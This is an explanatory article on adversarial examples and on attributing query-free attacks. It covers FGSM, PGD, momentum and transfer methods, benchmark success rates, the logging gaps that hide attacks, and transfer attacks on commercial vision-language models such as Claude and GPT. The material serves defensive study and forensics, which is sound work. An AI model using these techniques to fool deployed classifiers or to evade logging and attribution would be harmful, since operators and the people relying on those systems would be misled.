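# Detecting adversarial examples and attributing attacks that never query the target model

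## Adversarial examples, what an attacker can see, and what a defender can record

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, the input is a photograph. The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but an image-recognition model that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered one, often with high confidence. Researchers try to detect adversarial examples, which means telling them from ordinary inputs, and to attribute them, which means working out where they came from. There is little evidence for either task when the attacker prepares the input on other models and sends it to the target only once.

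Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural-network classifier uses these numbers to compute a probability for each label, then returns the most probable one.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a different label of their choosing. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one illustration, the image model AlexNet labels a column of altered photographs "ostrich". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early instances of such attacks to 1988 and, for spam filters,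 to 2004. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats vulnerability to such small changes as a general property of convolutional networks, a common family of image models.

The usual formal definition needs a few symbols. Let x be the original image, c(x) its true label, f the classifier and δ the perturbation, meaning the difference between the altered image and the original. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

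f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), with the size of δ at most ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), who survey 164 attacks on image classifiers in *SoK*, call an attack untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The definition of an adversarial example also assumes that the change preserves the true label, so a picture of a panda still shows a panda. The defender normally sees only x + δ, not the x in the definition, and has to guess whether any δ was added.

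### Measuring the change

A budget requires a way to measure the change, and the two most common measures are the l-infinity and l-2 distances. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. The l-2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

If an attacker changes a four-pixel greyscale image from (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) to (0.17, 0.53, 0.67, 0.93), every pixel moves by 0.03, so the l-infinity distance is 0.03 and the l-2 distance is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. If the attacker instead raises only the first pixel, to 0.26, the l-2 distance is still 0.06, but the l-infinity distance is now 0.06 too. Both changes are within an l-2 budget of 0.06, but only the first is within an l-infinity budget of 0.03.

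The gap between the two measures widens with the size of the image. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers. Changing each by 0.03, a little under eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image, still gives an l-infinity distance of 0.03, but the l-2 distance is about 11.6. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used both measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but declined to say which was better, because no distance measure matches what people perceive as similar.

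### How an attacker finds the change

The four-pixel image is enough to show why such small changes can work. Suppose a very simple classifier computes the score

2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ + 1.3

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The original image scores 0.10, a cat. The altered image (0.17, 0.53, 0.67, 0.93) scores −0.08, a dog. The attacker darkened the pixels with positive weights and brightened those with negative weights, so all four changes pushed the score the same way, by 0.18 in total. Brightening all four pixels by 0.03 would have left the score exactly where it was, because the effects cancel.

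Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalize this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an image has n numbers and the average size of a weight is m, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε can shift the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise doesn't have this effect because the shifts from individual pixels mostly cancel out. In the 2013 experiments on handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% of images right when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

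A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on all the others, so the attacker uses the input gradient instead. The input gradient lists, for every number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. The loss is a number that is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network. Developers run the same calculation during training to adjust the model and lower the loss, while the attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

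The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, y the correct label and ∇ₓ L the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. The attack on the four-pixel image was FGSM with ε = 0.03. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A stronger network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits easily at this budget because they are almost pure black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image model of the time, gave a photograph. They used ε = 0.007, which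 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

FGSM is fast but crude, because in a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a model's resistance. In the l-infinity version each step is

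xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls the image back whenever a step has carried it outside the budget. For l-infinity, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For l-2, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. On the four-pixel classifier, three steps of 0.01 arrive exactly where FGSM did, since the weights there never change. On a real network the repeated attack usually does better.

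PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at almost the same loss, but the resulting images were about as far apart as points picked at random. One photograph therefore has many adversarial versions that work about equally well, and an investigator who reruns the right attack on the right model is unlikely to get the same pixels.

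Real attackers may not use gradients. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. Research on attribution mostly studies the gradient methods and others derived from them, so its results may not apply to images altered in a photo editor.

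### What the attacker can see, and what the logs then hold

Both formulas use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. How an attacker gets around that requirement determines what evidence the defender has afterwards. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and black-box if the attacker has little or none. For an investigator, "black-box" is too broad, because it covers both attackers who query the target a thousand times and attackers who never query it. Suya and colleagues therefore divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final input.

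With full access, the attacker has the target model, perhaps because its owner published it or someone stole it, and can compute gradients directly on their own machine. *Full AI Model Access*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, points out that a thief can prepare and test the attack offline, where it is hard to detect. The deployed classifier's log then contains only one relevant entry, the attack. A theft may have left traces in other records, such as a file server's logs, but not in the classifier's log.

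Some attackers can only send inputs and read the model's answers. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can change the image slightly, query again, and estimate the gradient from how the probabilities changed. If it returns only a label, the attacker can use repeated queries to follow the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the operator keeps its inputs, the log will contain a series of closely related images with the answer to each. This record, called the query trace, is by far the most informative evidence a defender can hope to have.

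An attacker with no access to the target before the attack builds the adversarial example on surrogates, which are the attacker's own models that resemble the target. The attacker then relies on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer* describes this procedure, which amounts to a white-box attack on the surrogate. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware to evade a victim's filter but has no way to test it against that filter. The log holds one entry here too, so the defender cannot tell from it whether the attacker knew everything about the target or had never queried it before.

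The distinction between attacks that query the target model and attacks that don't is not always sharp. MITRE's *Verify Attack* notes that an attacker may check a finished input with a minimal number of queries, or on an offline copy, and may then use it against many devices that run the same model. A few scattered test queries give a defender much less evidence than a query trace would.

All this depends on the operator logging the right information. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the documentation for logging on Amazon's hosted AI models, shows a good log entry, which includes the time, the account, the role and session that made the call, the model, and the full input and output. But logging is off by default, and the system stores images only if the customer has selected them, so a defender who kept the default settings would not have even the one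 input the attacker sent.

European law will push some operators to log more. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the category. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, the legal minimum includes the input data only if the search led to a match. Logs that meet this minimum would therefore preserve an image altered to pass as somebody else, but not necessarily one that a person hiding from the system had altered to avoid a match.

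### What "source" can mean

Suppose an operator has kept the input and somebody asks for its source. "Source" could mean at least four things: the attack method, such as PGD with a given budget; the surrogate, which is the model whose gradients shaped the perturbation; the particular copy of the surrogate, if several exist; or the person behind the attack.

Investigators can identify the method and model used in an attack without identifying the attacker. Suppose a company runs an image filter on its website and licenses a version of it to twelve customers, making each copy slightly different so that it can recognise attacks built on that copy. A forbidden picture gets through the filter on the website. Investigators establish that the attacker used PGD, that the surrogate was the licensed version of the filter rather than a public model, and that it was the copy licensed to a hospital. They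 still do not know who did it. Forty people at the hospital could open the file, a contractor had it on a laptop, and an outsider may have taken it from either. The pixels depend on the model and the method, and would be the same whoever ran the attack.

Logs alone do not close this gap. The Amazon record identifies an account and a role, but several people may use the same role, or someone may have stolen access to it. *SEA* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2023) describes a system that matches query traces to known attack methods but explicitly does not aim to identify the precise attacker. Headlines saying that researchers can "attribute" adversarial examples usually refer to the method or the model.

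Attribution in any of these senses is a different task from detection. A detector accepts each arriving input or rejects it as adversarial, and need not identify its source. Nearly all the inputs it checks are benign. Attribution typically starts with an input that somebody already believes is adversarial, perhaps because a member of staff noticed the forbidden picture on the website, and picks the most likely source from a list of candidates. When an attacker sends an adversarial example without first querying the target, what can an investigator learn from it about the method, the surrogate, the copy or the person? And if no detector can reliably tell such inputs from ordinary ones, how much does that limit what the investigator can learn?

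## Attacks that never query the target: what counts and how well they work

An attack is query-free if the attacker sends nothing to the target model before the adversarial example itself. Suya and colleagues use the same criterion. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes transfer attacks more simply, as attacks that work offline. It can be hard to decide whether an attack is query-free, because the attacker may query something other than the target or benefit from queries that somebody else made.

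### Borderline cases

An attacker with no suitable surrogate can train one by sending the target many images and using its answers as labels. Papernot and colleagues built early black-box attacks this way in 2016 and 2017. The attacker then computes the adversarial example offline and sends it once, so the last step looks query-free. But *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) points out that training the surrogate takes many queries to the target, and Suya and colleagues class such attacks as interactive. The target's operator therefore has some record of the attack, though perhaps not a very useful one, because the training queries need not resemble the final image and the attacker may have sent them months earlier from another account.

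An attacker who rehearses on a different company's service leaves the query trace there. Suppose the attacker tunes an image over 800 queries to company A's filter and then sends it once to company B. For B, the attack is query-free. Any logs of the 800 queries would be with A, but B's investigator would have to think of asking for them, and A may not have kept them. If both companies license the same model from a third, the attacker has queried the target model through A's service.

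An attacker can also query the target without leaving a record the defender can read. Suya and colleagues mention models that run on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the chip that hides the model's parameters from the device's owner. The owner can query such a model as often as they like, and nobody else has a record of the queries unless the device reports them.

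Suppose an attacker prepares five versions of an image offline and sends them one at a time until one works. The attacker built the images without querying the target, but used its answers to choose between them. If each version had a 30% chance of success and the chances were independent, at least one would work 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Versions of the same image probably tend to fail together, so the real gain is smaller. Strictly, only the first attempt is query-free, and the operator's log holds up to five related images. Suya and colleagues extended the idea into a hybrid attack. They first tried candidates built on four surrogates, then ran a query-based method called Square Attack on the images where those candidates had failed. The hybrid and Square Attack alone both succeeded every time, but the hybrid averaged 117 queries and Square Attack alone averaged 2,317.

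Someone can also send an adversarial image that another person made. The sender never queried the target, but the maker may have queried it thousands of times to create the image. Any record of those queries would be in the target's log under the maker's account, possibly from years earlier. Clues in the pixels would also point to the maker's methods and models, which the sender may know nothing about.

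### What an attacker without access still has

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks by query access, how much detail the target's answers contain (from a single label to a score for every label), how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. A query-free attacker gets no answers, so query-free attacks differ mainly in the attacker's data.

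Most of these attackers download a pretrained model to use as the surrogate, so they can benefit from its training data without handling that data themselves. For example, if the surrogate and the target were both trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the attacker benefits from the overlap. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such attacks by the surrogate's training data. They found that researchers had most often explored the case where this data overlaps completely with the target's.

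In practice, attackers probably often have plenty of data that poorly matches the target's training data. Someone attacking a private medical classifier, for example, may have many ordinary photographs but no medical scans. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for this situation, and they cite evidence that removing the overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training data can greatly reduce success. High success rates between two ImageNet models are therefore weak evidence about a target with unusual, private training data.

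A less visible assumption concerns the target's architecture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that many systems that answer questions about pictures use a pretrained image encoder such as CLIP. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that the rest of the system uses. CLIP is an openly available model that matches pictures with captions. An attacker who uses it as a surrogate may therefore have a model closely related to one component of a commercial product, even though the product's maker has published nothing about the design.

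Li and colleagues tried to remove most of these advantages. In their "no-box" setting, the attacker makes no queries, has no pretrained model or access to the target's training data, and can collect only a few images from the same domain. They used at most 20, from two classes. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images memorizes them, so they trained a network to redraw each image as a chosen example of its class, which requires it to tell the two classes apart. The attacker then alters an image so that the network's output moves away from the correct example and towards one from the other class.

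Li and colleagues cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100% to 15.4%, using ten face images for each attack and a budget of 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 255-step scale. An attack built on a pretrained face-recognition model did about as well. The result is from 2020, so it is weak evidence about current services, but it shows that an attacker can sometimes succeed with very little data.

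Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, describe an earlier attempt as no-box only "in a loose sense" and use no substitute model themselves. They report fooling ten well-known ImageNet models 98.13% of the time on average. If an attacker used a method like this, an investigator could not trace the image to a substitute model, because there wouldn't be one.

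### Keeping the perturbation from overfitting

The main obstacle for an attacker who uses a surrogate is overfitting, where a perturbation relies on details of the surrogate that no other model shares, much as a model can memorize its training examples and fail on new ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks. They used 1,000 photographs, an l-infinity budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, a single surrogate, the convolutional network ResNet-50. The table gives some of their untargeted success rates in percent. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate.

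| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 |
| Repeated small steps | 99.6 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 99.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 41.4 |
| Intermediate features (FIA) | 98.0 | 12.6 | 33.1 | 41.1 |
| Intermediate features (BFA) | 98.4 | 52.7 | 82.3 | 44.6 |
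| Four surrogates at once | 99.4 | 32.2 | 65.3 | 43.4 |
| Varied surrogate and input (OPS) | 99.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 |

An attack that takes repeated steps fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, twice as often as a single-step attack, but it works less well on both transformers. The additional steps mostly fit the perturbation to the surrogate.

Momentum is the simplest remedy. Instead of following only the current gradient, the attacker keeps a running total of the directions so far:

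gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹))

Here μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. The attacker divides each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values so that one unusually large gradient does not dominate the total. Momentum keeps the perturbation from overfitting to small irregularities in the surrogate's loss that matter at only one point along the path. In the benchmark, momentum roughly doubled the attack's success on ViT.

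In random resizing, the attacker shrinks or enlarges a copy of the image by a random amount and pads it to a fixed size before computing each gradient. This changes how the perturbation's pixels line up with the surrogate's filters at every step, which reduces overfitting to one exact scale and position. It also helps the perturbation survive the resizing that many services apply to uploaded images.

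Other attacks target a middle layer of the surrogate instead of its final output. Different networks often compute similar intermediate features, such as textures or parts of objects, and then combine them differently, so attacking these features should keep the perturbation from overfitting to how the surrogate turns them into labels. FIA, one such method, hides random parts of the image many times and averages the resulting gradients to find the features that consistently support the correct label, then suppresses them. On ViT it did slightly worse than momentum alone. BFA, which also tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from ones that other models share, did much better, so success depends heavily on which features are attacked.

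Using several surrogates together makes an attack less dependent on the peculiarities of any one of them. Suppose raising a certain pixel would increase one surrogate's loss by 3 units and lower the loss of two others by 2 units each. An attacker with only the first model would raise the pixel, but one who adds up all three losses would lower it, because the total effect of raising it is −1. In practice, attackers average the models' probabilities, raw scores or losses. The four surrogates in the table are all convolutional networks and share tendencies that a transformer may lack, which may be why success on ViT, a transformer, is still only 32%.

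OPS, the most successful untargeted attack in the benchmark, varies both the surrogate, by applying transformations, and the image, by adding random perturbations. Attackers can also combine methods. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs, and the best combined several surrogates with a method that cuts the image into blocks and transforms each differently. It reached a 78.5% success rate in untargeted tests.

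A query-free attacker cannot measure its success on the real target, and results on the surrogate are a poor guide to when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that attacks reached full success on their surrogates almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising for much longer. One targeted attack's success rate on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it for longer. In another test, against a defended model, success peaked after about ten steps even though the surrogate's loss was still increasing.

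Why such perturbations transfer at all is the subject of the next section.

### Targeted attacks and defended models

The high figures in the table are for attacks that count any wrong label as a success. When Wang and colleagues required a particular label and allowed 300 steps, most attacks did far worse. The best on average was L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine at each step. With examples made on ResNet-50, it reached 84.3% on Swin and 41.5% on ViT, but 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. Several other methods stayed under 5% on ViT. The results list OPS at 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, but I would not rely on that figure. The same attack reached only 19.7% on VGG-16, an older network with no defence, and Wang and colleagues describe all the targeted attacks as having limited effect on defended models.

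The last column of the table shows results for an adversarially trained model, which its developers attacked during training and taught to label the altered images correctly. Six of the eight attacks have success rates between 39% and 44% on this model, including some that barely transfer to any other. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, even if the model would also have mislabelled the unaltered photograph, so much of that roughly 40% is probably ordinary error.

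*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts an attack as successful only if it changes the model's answer. It tested untargeted attacks from an ordinary surrogate on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a smaller l-infinity budget of 4/255. LGV, which trains the surrogate further to produce many variants of it, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 90% of the time and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 2.9% of the time. All ten pure transfer attacks stayed below 3% on the adversarially trained network. Square Attack, which queries the target, reached 16% on that network, and a strong white-box attack reached 44%. Adversarial training therefore protects much better against a query-free attacker than against one who can see the model.

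Attacks on defended models can succeed somewhat more often when the attacker uses an adversarially trained surrogate. Against Swin-L, one of the best-defended models that Djilani and colleagues tested, this raised the success rate of the Ghost Networks attack from 0.5% to 8.2%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change cut it from 49% to 18%. Zheng and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way. An attacker who cannot query the target has to guess how its developers trained it, and a wrong guess makes the attack much less likely to succeed.

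### Commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a written prompt and answer in text. They have no fixed list of labels, so a targeted attacker aims for a description instead. For example, the attacker might choose a picture of a sailing boat and alter a photograph of a dog so that the model describes a boat while people still see the dog.

The surrogates are usually openly available image encoders. If f₁ to f_M are the encoders, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes

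D(f₁(x + δ), f₁(x_target)) + … + D(f_M(x + δ), f_M(x_target)), with the size of δ at most ε,

where D measures how far apart two sets of features are. Jia and colleagues match features of the whole picture and also of small groups of patches, and they vary brightness and colour balance during the attack so that the perturbation depends less on any one encoder.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested this kind of attack on 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used three versions of CLIP as surrogates, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 1,000 pairs of original and target pictures. Each model described the altered picture and the target picture, and the attack counted as a success if GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5. Their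 method filters out fine-grained parts of the gradient, which tend to be specific to the surrogate, and it beat the strongest earlier attack by 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6.

Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that targeted attacks succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. But *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models did. That paper tested a different task, in which the attacker supplied altered picture-and-text pairs and the model classified each pair as matching or not.

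Success rates here also depend heavily on the attacker's goal. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), the same method fooled Claude 3.5 in 67% of trials but produced the content the attacker wanted in only 26%. For an earlier method, the rates were 52% and 7%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that plain transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones because commercial models differ more from the surrogates. In its commercial tests, every method used several surrogates and random resizing.

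These results show that query-free attacks on large commercial systems are practical at a budget of 16/255. They do not measure how likely a particular attacker is to succeed, since that attacker may want something more exact than a roughly similar description.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Suppose a model labels 75 of 100 photographs correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel ten more without changing its other answers. Wang and colleagues' measure gives a success rate of 35%, because it counts all 35 photographs the model now gets wrong. Djilani and colleagues' measure gives 10%, because it counts only the ten answers that changed. Counting only the photographs that the model originally labelled correctly gives 13%.

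Average success rates can also mislead when they include the surrogate models. Wang and colleagues report an average of 66.8% over 13 models for the attack with four surrogates, but those 13 include the surrogates, which the attack fools almost every time. The average over the other nine is 52.2%.

Papers use different budgets, and they don't all enforce the same stated budget equally strictly. Suya and colleagues found that some attacks' success rates fell below 60% when they halved the budget from 16/255 to 8/255, although most attacks on ordinary models succeed almost every time with a sufficiently large budget. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) alters the compressed code from which an image generator reconstructs a picture. Examples made using ResNet-50 fooled ViT 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best rival tested. But the method enforced the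 16/255 budget only as a penalty during the search, so individual pixels could exceed it, and part of its lead may come from larger changes.

Separate laboratories get similar results when their set-ups match. Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes the rival attacks that Shaar and colleagues transferred from ResNet-50 to ViT, and the two sets of results differ by no more than about four percentage points. Large disagreements between papers are therefore more likely to come from different test conditions than from chance.

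Some of those conditions are easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers often test images at full numerical precision, whereas a real attacker usually has to save the image as a file, which rounds the pixel values. Suya and colleagues object to comparing attacks after a fixed number of steps, because one method may take twice as long per step as another, and a real attacker cares about the time available. They also point out that researchers learn which attack works best on a target only by testing attacks on it, while an attacker who gets one attempt has to choose beforehand.

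A company that wants to estimate its own risk knows the target model but not which surrogate an attacker will use. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible and propose choosing a few by their similarity to the target. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). The tester gives both models the same inputs, measures how similar each model's internal responses are for every pair of inputs, and compares the two sets of similarities to get a score from 0 to 1.

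Cox and Bunzel recommend using at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, including at least one similar to the target and one dissimilar. They suggest starting with a CKA score of at least 0.55 for similar models and at most 0.35 for dissimilar ones, since most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another. Similar surrogates should produce the attacks most likely to transfer, while dissimilar ones may reveal weaknesses that similar ones don't. The tester then uses regression to estimate the overall risk from the results.

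The proposal has not been tested experimentally, so no one yet knows how well such an estimate would predict real attacks. Djilani and colleagues' results show that an adversarially trained surrogate can do many times better against a defended target, which suggests that a company with such a target should also include at least one such surrogate in its tests, whatever its CKA score.

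## Why adversarial examples transfer from one model to another

A perturbation computed from one network's gradients can fool a separately trained network, although the two have different parameters and often different architectures. Some explanations of transfer start from how models respond to small changes in the input, and others from patterns in the training data. These explanations overlap a good deal but differ on when transfer should fail, and researchers have built several cases where it does.

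Szegedy and colleagues, who first observed transfer, tested whether it depends on the two networks being trained on the same images. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples built on a network from the first half fooled that network every time. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of them. A network with the original architecture, trained on the other half, misclassified only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size.

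Szegedy and colleagues started with the smallest perturbations that would fool the first network, about 0.06 per pixel. When they enlarged these to 0.1, the network trained on the other half of the data misclassified 43% of the images, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7% errors. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared training images, but an attacker who wants it has to use larger perturbations than are needed to fool the surrogate.

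Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie close to every image but almost never be hit by chance, like rational numbers among the reals. If so, transfer is puzzling, because two networks would need to have weak points in exactly the same places.

### Nearly linear models

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected that view. They moved an image of a digit further and further in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, and the model mislabeled it over a wide range of distances. They argued that a perturbation works if it is large enough and points broadly in the direction that increases the loss, so it doesn't need to reach an exact point.

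To explain why one direction should work on several models, they proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. That classifier has nearly the same weights whichever sample of the data it learns from, since otherwise it would do badly on new images. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions, linear classifiers that output a probability. The two models learned to tell 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST and ended up with similar weights, so they will have similar adversarial examples.

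Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by building adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which behaves much less linearly because it responds strongly only near particular stored points, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. With nine wrong digits available, chance agreement would be about 11%, or somewhat more because errors cluster on a few digits.

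Averaging over many networks did not remove the vulnerability to adversarial examples either. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks trained from different random starting points. Examples designed to fool just one of them gave the combined model an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for examples designed to fool the combined model.

Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linear behaviour does not explain every mistake that transfers between models, but a result in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with their account. Attacks built on ResNet-50 using momentum caused VGG-16, which is also convolutional, to mislabel 57.9% of photographs, but caused the transformer ViT to mislabel only 14.5%. All three models sort photographs into the same ImageNet categories, so if each resembled one linear classifier fixed by the data, the architecture should make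 much less difference.

### Gradient alignment

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) replaced this general resemblance with a quantity that anyone with both models can measure. Let g and ĝ be the gradients of the target's loss and the surrogate's loss at the original image. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about δ · g, the sum over all pixels of each pixel's change multiplied by the target's gradient at that pixel.

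The attacker doesn't know g. With an l-2 budget of ε, the best step against the surrogate has length ε and points along the surrogate's gradient:

δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Putting this δ into δ · g gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. An attacker with full access uses g itself and gets a rise of ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the move to another model, and researchers call it gradient alignment.

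If the budget is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 4 and the cosine is 0.2, the target's loss rises by 0.5 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.4. With full access, it would rise by 0.5 × 4 = 2.0.

Whether raising the loss by 0.4 is enough depends on how confident the target was. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If that probability starts at 90%, the transferred attack lowers it to about 60% and the white-box attack lowers it to about 12%. With only two possible labels, only the white-box attack succeeds. The transferred attack would also succeed with a budget of 0.74 if the gradient stayed the same over the longer distance.

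In an image with many pixels, a cosine of 0.2 is much larger than chance would produce. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3072, or 0.018, in magnitude, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. A random perturbation with the same budget would therefore raise or lower the loss by about 0.036. A perturbation along the surrogate's gradient changes the loss by eleven times as much and reliably raises it.

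Under an l-infinity budget of ε, the attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The first-order rise in the target's loss is ε times the total size of the target's gradient at pixels where the two models' gradient signs agree, minus ε times the total where they disagree. If the signs agree on pixels that account for 60% of the total size of the target's gradient, the attack achieves 60% minus 40%, or 20%, of the white-box effect.

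Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, never queried the target, and repeated the experiment ten times. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks. When the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the target's, the perturbations for the two models were more similar, and the transferred attack came closer to matching a white-box attack on the target. The main results also held for Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app without removing any.

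The formula doesn't cover transfer to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and have no gradient to align with. On the digits, attacks built on other models fooled random forests easily. One tree distinguished 8s from 9s by checking whether a single pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An l-2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross such a threshold on every path through a tree. The malware attacks changed only a few features, and random forests resisted them much better.

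The formula gives the effect of an attack once the cosine is known, but it does not explain why two separately trained models have aligned gradients.

### Why simpler surrogates often work better

A model's complexity is its capacity to fit its training data closely. Developers can limit it by regularisation, for example by penalising large weights during training. Demontis and colleagues found that complex targets tend to have larger input gradients (a larger ‖g‖), which makes them easier to fool, but that complex surrogates tend to produce attacks that transfer worse.

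The loss of a complex surrogate has many small peaks, and retraining the model on a different sample of the same data shifts their positions. An attack that climbs to the nearest peak may therefore stop where the target has no peak. Demontis and colleagues trained each surrogate on ten different training sets and measured how much its loss varied at the same attack point. Attacks on surrogates with more variable losses transferred worse on average. Momentum and random resizing are meant to reduce this same overfitting, which here comes from the choice of surrogate.

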